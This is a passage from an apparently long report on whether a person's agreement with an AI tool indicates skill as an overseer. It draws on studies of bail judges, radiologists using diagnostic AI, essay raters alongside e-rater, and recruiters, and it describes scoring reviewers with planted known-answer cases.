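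Blame is probably the most important of these consequences. A judge who releases someone on her own judgement may have to answer for it if that person commits a serious crime, particularly if she faces re-election. If the tool recommended release, she can point to the recommendation. She needs less protection from blame when she detains someone, because a needless detention never shows up as a mistake. The recommendation may therefore make her more willing to release a borderline defendant, even if it doesn't change her view of the risk.

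Pretrial officers may feel the same pressure. In the mid-Atlantic city, officers could recommend going against the tool if a supervisor approved, and they did so in about 8% of cases. Nearly all of those recommendations were for detention. The officers may have had information about these defendants that the tool didn't use. But they would have shown the same pattern if they were mainly worried about visible mistakes.

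Release rates in that city also dropped by about 14 percentage points at the threshold where the tool's advice switched from release to detention, although defendants on either side had nearly the same underlying score. Judges saw the rounded score change from 5 to 6 at the same threshold, so some may have thought the risk had jumped. Others may have found it harder to justify release with a recommendation to detain on file. Either reason would have raised judges' agreement with the tool, and the court's records don't show which reason a judge had.

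## Doctors and diagnostic AI in practice

Courts never learn how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Medicine has a similar but smaller problem, because a cancer that a doctor misses usually keeps growing until somebody finds it. Researchers can therefore sometimes check, months or years later, whether the doctor or the AI was right.

Diagnostic AI can mark a suspicious spot on an image or give the whole examination a risk score. It can also sort examinations, for example by moving one to the top of the queue or sending it to one radiologist instead of two. Ultrasound software also takes measurements and drafts reports, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026). A radiologist's agreement is easy to log when she accepts or dismisses a mark, but much harder to log when she glances at an image because the software has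 sorted it as low-risk.

A biopsy can settle whether a suspicious spot is cancer, but in screening only women whom radiologists recall for more tests can have one. This is the selective labels problem again. For everyone else, screening programmes wait to see whether an interval cancer appears, meaning one diagnosed between a normal screening and the next scheduled one. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram and others grew afterwards, so they don't prove that a reader made a mistake. Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so researchers compare the doctor's reading with that of a panel of specialists.

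### Computer-aided detection in American mammography

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998, long before modern AI, and within about a decade most American radiologists were using one. The software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided whether any of them justified recalling the woman.

Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the detection software during the study. At those seven, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the number of cancers found stayed at about 4.2 per 1,000 mammograms.

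The software later improved and mammography became digital, but the results didn't get much better. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared readings by 271 radiologists with and without the software. The detection rate was 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both ways, sensitivity was lower with the software. Neither study assigned the software at random, so other differences between the readings may have affected the results.

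Nearly all the marks were false alarms, so a good radiologist had to dismiss nearly all of them. Scoring radiologists by how often they acted on the marks would have rewarded needless recalls.

Hospitals can still adopt a tool widely without noticing that it performs poorly. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A hospital that took ignored alerts as a sign of weak doctors would often have faulted them for correctly dismissing false alarms.

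### Modern AI in screening programmes

Newer systems, trained on very large collections of mammograms, have done much better. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

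Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), show 1.55 interval cancers (those that screening missed) per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

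These figures describe the performance of the whole system. The improvement could have come from the marks, from radiologists taking extra care with examinations scored 10, or from giving the second radiologist only the riskiest examinations. A radiologist in the AI group may have become better or worse at reading mammograms without the overall figures showing it.

Other programmes have had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI-assisted double reading in Denmark raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and lowered false positives from 2.39% to 1.63%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader,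 but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% compared with 95.2%).

The researchers then ran Google's system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new data differed enough from the old that they needed to reset the system's threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious. Software updates can also change how a system scores mammograms. A newer version of one mammography system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Either kind of change could raise or lower a radiologist's agreement rate even if she reads exactly as she did before.

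### How German radiologists responded to the AI

In the German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), 119 radiologists at 12 sites read mammograms from 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose separately whether to use a viewer with AI support. After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the AI viewer and 5.7 when neither did, and the recall rate was no higher with AI.

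The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal from the start. For the most suspicious ones, it gave no warning until the radiologist had recorded her own reading. If she had seen nothing suspicious, an alert then showed her the region in question and prompted her to reconsider.

Radiologists received this alert for 2,233 examinations. They accepted 1,077 alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were right. If cancer was as common among the rejected alerts as among the accepted ones, about 219 of the rejections missed a cancer. Radiologists presumably rejected the least convincing alerts, so the true number is probably lower. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for later cancers in these women after two to three years. Until then, we can't tell from the 48% acceptance rate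 whether the radiologists judged the alerts well.

The examinations that the AI tagged as normal provide a better argument for agreeing with it. Radiologists in the AI group sent 8,032 of them to consensus meetings, which led to 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, or about 94 needless recalls for every cancer. In the researchers' model, if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Whether finding 20 cancers justifies that many recalls depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against a frightening false alarm.

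Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. Less time may be reasonable for easy images, but Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tags may work partly through automation bias, by making radiologists less inclined to recall a woman whose examination is tagged as normal.

Some radiologists in the study read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult images. The researchers had to adjust their analysis for this. The same habit could mislead any employer who calculates agreement from software logs. In the AI viewer's log, such a radiologist would appear to agree with the AI almost every time, because she used the viewer mainly for easy cases.

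Even without this selection, most agreement in screening is about healthy women, who make up more than 99% of those screened. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* found that British readers working without AI agreed with each other less often about women who turned out to have cancer. A high overall agreement rate can therefore hide frequent disagreement about the women who have cancer.

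Radiologists may also check an AI more closely than they check a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that another radiologist or an AI had already annotated. They agreed with the human 93% of the time and with the AI 80% of the time. The odds that they would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Their final decisions were still less accurate after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the human readers and the radiologists didn't catch enough of them.

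### Why accurate predictions helped radiologists so little

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether radiologists who look hard at an AI's answers accept the good ones and reject the bad ones. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients and estimate the probability of various diseases. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predicted probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The clinical history included information such as vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

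The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved towards them but did not become more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading but hurt those who were confident.

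Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes in how people combine evidence. Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia. From the X-ray, a radiologist puts the odds that a particular patient has it at 3 to 1, a 75% chance. The AI's prediction alone also implies odds of 3 to 1. If the two judgements rest on unrelated evidence, she should multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. But if both rest on the same cloudy patch in the image, the AI's prediction adds nothing, and she should stay at 75%. Radiologists in the experiment combined the two as if the evidence were unrelated, although they and the AI used the same X-ray.

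They also gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which the paper calls automation neglect. If the evidence in the example really is unrelated, a radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight multiplies her odds by the square root of 3 (about 1.7) instead of 3, and ends up at about 84% when she should be at 90%. In the paper's model, a person who makes only this mistake still does better with the AI than without it, but double-counting shared evidence can make the AI's help harmful.

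In the mammogram experiment with planted errors, radiologists relied on the AI too much, the opposite of automation neglect, perhaps because a suggested category is easier to copy than a probability.

Some doctors also don't act on good advice when the question is much simpler. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, surveyed 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. In 339 readings, the doctor at first missed a subtle collapsed lung on the X-ray. After a correct AI alert, doctors ordered a CT scan in 211 of these cases but not in the other 128. Every AI output in the survey was right, so the survey can't show whether the doctors who changed their minds would also have followed a false alert.

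In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's history, which the AI never saw. Like bail judges, they may therefore have good reasons to disagree with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

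Participants varied widely in skill, and about 50 of the 227 were at least as accurate as the AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists and found that experience, specialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI assistance. Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones.

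### What agreement missed in four medical tasks

To tell influence from coincidence, researchers need to know what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that recorded this, with more than 300 practitioners and about 15,000 decisions. Doctors gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. Most of the AI systems were simulated, with accuracy set at 70% or 80%.

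The paper's influence index is

(chance-corrected agreement between the final answer and the AI) − (chance-corrected agreement between the first answer and the AI)

Suppose a doctor's first answers match the AI's in 70 of 100 cases and her final answers match in 79. If she would match it half the time by chance, correcting for chance gives 0.40 and 0.58, and the index is the difference, 0.18. A doctor who agrees with the AI 79% of the time both before and after seeing its answers has an index of zero.

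| Task | Agreement | Agreements that were wrong | Influence index | AI errors caught (estimate) | Final accuracy (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 11% | 0.13 | 55% | 83% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 79% | 27% | 0.18 | 29% | 66% |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 4% | 0.27 | 87% | 88% |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 9% | 0.00 | 68% | 78% |

The last two columns follow from the published agreement figures and the accuracy of each AI. For example, the AI was wrong on 30% of the heart traces, and doctors ended up sharing its error in about 21% of all cases (27% of 79%), so they caught roughly nine of every 30 errors. The estimates treat every answer as either right or wrong, which is only approximately true of the endoscopy task because some videos required a severity score.

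Doctors reading heart traces agreed with the AI more often than those reading spine X-rays but were far less accurate, partly because their task was harder. Their first answers were right only 56% of the time. The AI helped them a good deal, since they changed an answer to match it in about 10% of decisions and most of those changes were improvements. They must therefore have made most of the errors they shared with the AI before seeing its answer, as the doctors in the primary-care simulation also seem to have done.

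In the knee study, radiologists changed an answer to match the AI in only 3% of decisions, so nearly all of their 71% agreement with it was already present in their first answers. When their first answer was wrong, they rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted it. The paper reports an overall index of 0.00, which is hard to reconcile with its breakdown, where every subgroup has an index above zero. The AI therefore probably had a small influence on the radiologists.

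The index is a limited measure of good oversight because it rises whenever a doctor moves towards the AI, whether the AI is right or wrong. A doctor who always switches to the AI's answer gets the highest score she can. Campagner and colleagues therefore report the index alongside measures of whether changes of mind were for the better.

In the heart-trace task, novices agreed with the AI more often than experts did. On the spine X-rays, doctors whose first answers were more accurate agreed with the AI as often as the others, though only seven doctors took part. On the knee scans, the more accurate radiologists agreed with the AI two or three percentage points more often than the others. Higher agreement went with less expertise in one task and slightly more skill in another, so an employer couldn't know in advance whether a high agreement rate indicated more skill or less.

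### Skill after routine use of AI

Even a sound measurement of a doctor's skill may go out of date, because relying on AI could weaken the skill. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. Doctors track their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). The software helps while it is on. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which it raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

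Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software came into routine use with those done in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop that was unlikely to be due to chance.

The doctors may have grown used to relying on the software. But the study had no comparison group, and Sánchez notes that seasonal variation, a longer-term trend or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments for Britain's Science Media Centre that the doctors may have been more tired. The study's count of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it.

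Sánchez searched the literature in July and August 2026 and found no other study that measured loss of skill directly. The Polish result is an early warning, and nobody knows whether the loss lasts or occurs in other specialties. If the loss is real, a hospital that rated these doctors competent before the software arrived would have needed to reassess them within months. Their agreement with the AI would not reveal the decline. A doctor who finds fewer polyps on her own has more reason to rely on the software's marks, so her agreement rate would probably rise.

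### Rising agreement in a large hospital system

Agreement with AI rose in one American hospital system. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed the radiologist where to look.

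Radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. In the first year they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. The researchers say this could reflect either learning, as radiologists found out how often the flags were right, or automation bias. Over the same period, the average number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which might also have led them to accept more flags. Patient deaths stayed roughly the same after the software arrived.

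Even after years of use, some of the radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none. Experience had no clear relationship with agreement. The system also recorded how often each radiologist moved the pointer over an alert to look at it. Those who looked at about 26% of alerts accepted 91% of the flagged clots. Those who looked at only 8% accepted 81%, and so did those who looked at 45%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group was mostly bypassing the software and the 45% group was checking it closely, a difference an employer could not see from the agreement rate alone.

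Whether radiologists should accept nearly every flag depends on how often the flags are right. A review of similar tools found an average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86%. Suppose that 15% of scans show a clot. With those figures, only 53% of a tool's flags would be right, and a radiologist who accepted them all would diagnose clots in many patients who had none. If the tool's specificity were 97% instead, 84% of its flags would be right, the same as the average acceptance rate in this hospital system. Radiologists who accepted nearly every flag would then be slightly too trusting, and those who rejected half would miss many real clots.

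Later scans help only a little in determining whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan the AI had analysed, 1,375 had another within 30 days. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan and the AI had not, both found no clot in 54% of the later scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

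No clinical study has yet measured whether doctors who agree with AI more often have better or worse patient outcomes. This is hard to measure partly because serious misses are rare. At the MASAI trial's rate of about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms would have about eight, and chance could easily make it five or eleven. The lung-clot data are more promising because they link each radiologist's decisions to what later happened to the patient, including bleeding, readmission and death. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use these data to estimate how AI affects radiologists' skill and patients' health. To learn whether agreement is a good sign, researchers would also need to compare outcomes between patients whose radiologists accept nearly every AI flag and patients whose radiologists reject half.

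## When agreement does indicate skill

Most problems with using agreement to measure skill arise because overseers see the AI's answer before they give their own. When people answer without seeing it and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, agreement with an accurate AI should rank them by skill. The best evidence that this can work comes from comparing people with their peers.

### Doctors and forecasters who agree with their peers

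*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) gave each person a similarity score, the average percentage of cases on which that person made the same decision as each of the others. It compared these scores with people's accuracy in four existing datasets with known right answers.

| Decision | People | Cases | Correlation between similarity and accuracy |
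|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a woman after a mammogram | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Call a skin lesion a melanoma | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Predict a geopolitical event | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Say which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking people by similarity gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and 0 would mean no relationship. These correlations are high for a method that doesn't use the right answers. The researchers also picked people by their similarity on some cases, and those people did better than average on other cases. Twenty to 30 decisions per person were enough to choose them.

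The method works because the strong performers resembled one another, while the weak ones were wrong in many different ways. It also needs an accurate source to compare people with. If errors are unrelated, a ten-point difference in accuracy produces an eight-point difference in agreement with a source that is right 90% of the time. With a source that is right 60% of the time, the difference in agreement is only two points, which would be hard to distinguish from noise.

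Agreement can indicate skill even when people's errors partly overlap. Errors overlapped moderately in all four datasets, and the link between agreement and accuracy also held in nearly all of the simulations in which Kurvers and colleagues made people's errors follow those of an "opinion leader". But each simulated person's accuracy stayed fixed, however closely their errors followed the leader's. An overseer who copies an AI takes on its accuracy along with its errors, so the simulations don't cover deference.

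The judges in these datasets were also all human. The same arithmetic applies when the source is an AI, but the data cover only agreement with the average of many peers. Averaging partly cancels out individual quirks, which doesn't happen with a single AI.

The mammograms were also unusual because 27 of the 155 women had cancer. In a screening programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who missed all of them would lose only 0.6 percentage points of agreement with a perfect source. A manager could fix this by giving radiologists a set of images with many known cancers, but then she would have the right answers and wouldn't need to measure agreement.

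### Machines as second readers

Some organisations already have a person and a machine score the same case and call in a second person only if the two scores differ. ETS, which runs the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, has a program called e-rater that scores the test's essays. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes how ETS used it. One human scored each essay, and that score stood if e-rater's was close enough. Otherwise a second human scored the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores, adding a third human score if those two were more than a point apart. E-rater's score was never included in the student's mark.

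ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) still lists an e-rater score as part of the marking, though its scoring section doesn't give the rule for disagreements. The 2014 summary doesn't specify whether the first human rater could see e-rater's score. If the rater could, the check would be much less useful, because copying the score would be the easiest way to avoid a second reading.

In this system, agreement saves one essay from a second reading but doesn't reduce the checks on the rater's next essay. This is quite different from relaxing oversight of people who agree often. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) recommends judging individual raters mainly on essays that experts have already scored, mixed in with the ordinary ones. It treats poor agreement between raters as a sign that something is wrong, but cautions that agreement can't confirm that raters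 are applying the scoring guide as intended.

An experiment with e-rater shows why a rater's agreement with the machine would be an unreliable way to judge her. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) biased the program to simulate training it on a less able group of students. The need for extra human readings rose by 5% to 8%, but final scores came closer to those from all-human scoring, presumably because more essays got a second human reading. A rater judged by her agreement with the biased program would have looked worse without changing how she read.

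Agreement is more useful for tracking a whole group of raters over time. An unchanged program gives the same essay the same score every year, whereas people's standards drift. If human scores rise steadily relative to the machine's, ETS can investigate whether its raters have become more generous, though the essays may have changed instead.

Breast screening can use AI in much the same way. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but AI can replace the second. If the AI agrees with the radiologist, her reading stands. Otherwise, another radiologist or a consensus meeting decides. The German screening software partly matched this design by holding back its alerts, but a radiologist who saw no "normal" tag on an image already knew something about how the AI had classified it.

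Skipping the second radiologist is safer when the first radiologist and the AI miss different cancers. In the British test of Google's system, the AI detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7%. At those rates, both would miss about 26 of every 100 cancers if their misses were unrelated, and about 46 if the radiologist missed every cancer that the AI missed. In these cases the two would agree that nothing is wrong, so no second radiologist would check the scan.

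### Recruiters who overrode a hiring test

Frequent overriding can be a sign of poor judgement even when people see the advice first. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies filling simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating, and their companies encouraged them to consider it but let them hire whomever they preferred.

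The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired an applicant while a better-rated one in the same pool went unhired. They divided the count by the most exceptions possible in that pool, because a recruiter whose applicants are all rated green can't make any. The average rate was 22%.

The main measure of a hire's quality was how long the worker stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training, so early departures were expensive. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation (about ten points) above average, that recruiter's hires stayed about 6% less time, or roughly six days for the median worker. The comparison was between recruiters at the same location with similar applicants.

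A recruiter may override the test because she learned something in an interview, or because she is biased or mistaken. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, both better information and stronger bias lead to more exceptions, so the exception rate can't distinguish them without data on how the hires turned out. If recruiters had made exceptions only when they knew better, those who made the most should have had the best hires.

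The data don't show job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants all turned her down would appear to have overridden the test. But the result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also followed applicants whom a recruiter passed over at first and hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than red applicants hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than those reds. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

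Recruiters might have accepted shorter stays to get more productive workers. The companies had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, which showed no sign that frequent overriders chose more productive workers.

The study makes a good case for looking into recruiters who override most often. The bail judges' override rates had no statistically significant relationship with their skill, so the link doesn't hold everywhere. Hoffman and colleagues note that private judgement may be worth more in complex jobs, and that the recruiters they studied generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Recruiters who never see how their overrides turn out have little chance to learn from them.

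A low exception rate is weaker evidence of skill than a high rate is evidence of a problem, because a recruiter who sorts applicants by the AI's colour rating and never reads a CV also makes no exceptions.

### Shared mistakes and private knowledge

Suppose five people read the same scans. Three trained together, are right 70% of the time, and make exactly the same mistakes. The other two are right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to anyone else's. Average agreement with the rest of the group is 83% for each of the three weaker readers and 70% for each of the two better ones. The agreement score therefore ranks the weaker readers above the better ones, even though the group's average accuracy is 78%, well above one half.

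Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that similarity can fail in this way when errors overlap more within some groups than others, though they saw no sign of it in their data. They did find that similarity correlated with accuracy only on cases where the majority was right, and not on "wicked" cases, where most people were wrong. The cases that matter most for an overseer are similar, because the AI is wrong in them.

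AI models can share mistakes as well. To count news reports of people relying too much on AI, Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 incidents and counted only those on which all three agreed. Two of the models were from OpenAI, so they might well have misread some incidents in the same way. One of the researchers also checked the models' ratings, which could catch shared mistakes that a unanimity rule would miss.

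A person may also disagree with a machine because she notices things it misses. Barkaoui and Woodworth report that, compared with human raters, e-rater seems more lenient about language errors, gives too much credit for organisation and occasionally gives too little for content. A rater who rightly gives a low mark to a well-organised essay with little content could therefore agree less with e-rater. They add that people and machines can give an essay the same mark for different reasons, so matching marks don't show that the rater judged the essay as intended.

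Agreement also depends on the mix of cases each person reviews. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found notable gaps between e-rater's average scores and human ones for essays from certain demographic groups. A rater who happened to get many of those essays would agree with e-rater less often than a colleague with the same standards. Assigning essays at random, as ETS recommends, largely prevents this. Claims and patients are often harder to assign at random because the most experienced people tend to get the difficult ones.

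### Keeping people blind when they have an AI of their own

An employer can hide its AI's answer from people, but it can't easily stop them from asking an AI themselves. Annotators, who label text or images for companies that build AI systems, could easily do this. Suppose a company checks their labels against those of a language model that is right 90% of the time. An honest annotator will disagree with the model fairly often, but one who pastes each item into the same model will agree with it on nearly all of them.

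The company has a reasonable chance of noticing the copying, because even a perfect annotator would agree with the model only 90% of the time. An annotator who agrees much more often than that over many items must share the model's mistakes, either because she is copying it or because the same items mislead them both. Under blind conditions, a very high agreement rate is a reason to investigate.

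Someone who uses a different model is much harder to spot. If that model is also right 90% of the time and makes unrelated errors, she will agree with the company's model on 82% of items, the same as a careful person with 90% accuracy. Her labels would be just as accurate, but the company would learn nothing about her own judgement. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, she will agree even more often, and her labels will be less useful for finding the company's errors.

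Supervision can help restrict access to AI. ETS notes that students' use of AI is difficult to control in unsupervised assignments but can be restricted in a formal test. A hospital could run a supervised reading session, but a company whose annotators work from home would find this harder. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is also more difficult to detect in tasks without a clear right answer, such as judging whether advice is wise.

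As in Prendergast's model, paying people for agreement does less harm when they can't see the answer they are meant to match. Over time, though, they may learn the AI's tendencies. An essay rater who discovered that e-rater gives higher scores for clear organisation could earn more by doing the same, even if she never saw a machine score.

### How much a blind score can reveal

To use blind agreement, an employer needs to know roughly how accurate its AI is on the work in question. It also needs people to judge the same cases or a random share of them, with a good number of cases per person. Twenty or thirty may be enough to pick a better-than-average group from a large pool, but they measure each individual only roughly. Someone whose true agreement rate with a 90% accurate AI is 82% could easily score 75% or 89% on 30 cases. If her errors were unrelated to the AI's, those scores would imply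 accuracies of about 81% and 99%. With 400 cases, the equivalent range would be roughly 88% to 92%. People judging blind take as long on each case as they would without an AI, so the employer would probably collect blind judgements only on a sample.

When an AI is very accurate, blind agreement with it can closely measure a person's accuracy, even if she and the AI make some of the same mistakes. On yes/no cases, her agreement rate and her accuracy can't differ by more than the AI's error rate. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a person who agrees with it blind on 95% of cases is between 94% and 96% accurate. A person who agrees on 70% is at most 71% accurate, and her employer has good reason to retrain her or give her different work.

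But people within that narrow range can have any catch rate. Suppose two people each agree blind with this AI on 9,500 of 10,000 cases. One is 94% accurate and makes all 100 of the AI's mistakes herself. The other is 96% accurate and gets those 100 cases right. The first would catch none of the AI's errors, while the second could catch them all. Even the second might miss some in her ordinary work, where she sees the AI's answer before forming her own.

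## Testing overseers with cases whose answers are known

To learn whether a reviewer catches the AI's errors, an employer has to see how she handles them, but ordinary work contains few. If the AI is wrong on 1% of claims, a batch of 200 contains about two errors on average, and about one batch in seven contains none. Someone would also have to work out the right answer to all 200 claims to find the errors. Planted cases avoid both problems because the employer knows the answers in advance and decides how many of the AI's verdicts are wrong.

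### Running the test

The employer first collects claims with known answers, including some the AI got wrong and some it got right. The best source of wrong verdicts is the AI's record of errors found through appeals, complaints or audits. If there are too few, someone has to create more. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a job-skills test in which candidates work with a live AI assistant and sometimes have to check its draft. When they told the model to state a falsehood, it refused in all five attempts and sometimes explained why, which would have exposed the trick. Their software now inserts the errors after the model finishes writing. It imitates two mistakes common in machine-written summaries: adding claims the source doesn't support and leaving out something relevant.

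The test also needs to include correct AI verdicts, to measure how often candidates wrongly override them. Peh and colleagues include true but surprising statements alongside the errors, so candidates can't succeed by rejecting whatever looks odd.

The employer then adds the planted claims to the ordinary queue, a few at a time and unmarked. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) did this in a hospital's breast-screening service, as reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They took 100 mammograms, half showing cancer and half from women whose results stayed clear for at least two more years. They gave the cases invented names and identity numbers and added them to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. All 14 had agreed in writing to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case.

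For each planted claim, the software records the AI's verdict and the reviewer's final answer, plus a blind judgement if the employer wants to know how the AI influenced her. It must also remove the claim as soon as she submits her decision, so that nobody receives a payment or a refusal letter. In the hospital, the researchers kept the planted mammograms out of official reporting, and a radiologist who tried to file an abnormal result learned then that the case was a test. Closed claims under invented names are the safest material, because a false verdict on a live claim could hurt a real patient if the software failed to intercept it.

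### Scoring one reviewer

Suppose the claims reviewer decides 100 planted claims, of which the AI got 20 wrong. She records her own judgement on each claim before seeing the AI's verdict, then gives a final answer.

| AI's verdict | Her first answer | Claims | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 18 | 16 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Right | 68 | 68 |

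Her catch rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and her false override rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. The next table compares her with two imaginary colleagues who gave the same first answers. One of them then accepts every AI verdict, and the other never changes her mind.

| Measure | The reviewer | Always accepts | Never changes her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 0% | 90% |
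| False override rate | 5% | 0% | 15% |
| Final accuracy | 92% | 80% | 86% |
| Sensitivity | 2.49 | undefined | 2.32 |
| Bias | 0.40 | undefined | −0.12 |
| Relative reliance on AI | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| Relative self-reliance | 89% | 0% | 100% |
| Reliance loss | 0.17 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Sensitivity and bias come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Imagine that each verdict gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, and she overrides when it passes a certain line. Sensitivity is the distance between her average suspicion of wrong verdicts and of right ones. Bias shows where she draws the line. The formulas are:

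sensitivity = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

bias = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false override rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z* of 50% is 0 and *z* of 84% is about 1. The reviewer's positive bias means she is somewhat reluctant to override. Her colleague who never changes her mind is slightly worse at telling wrong verdicts from right ones, and has a higher catch rate only because she overrides on weaker evidence.

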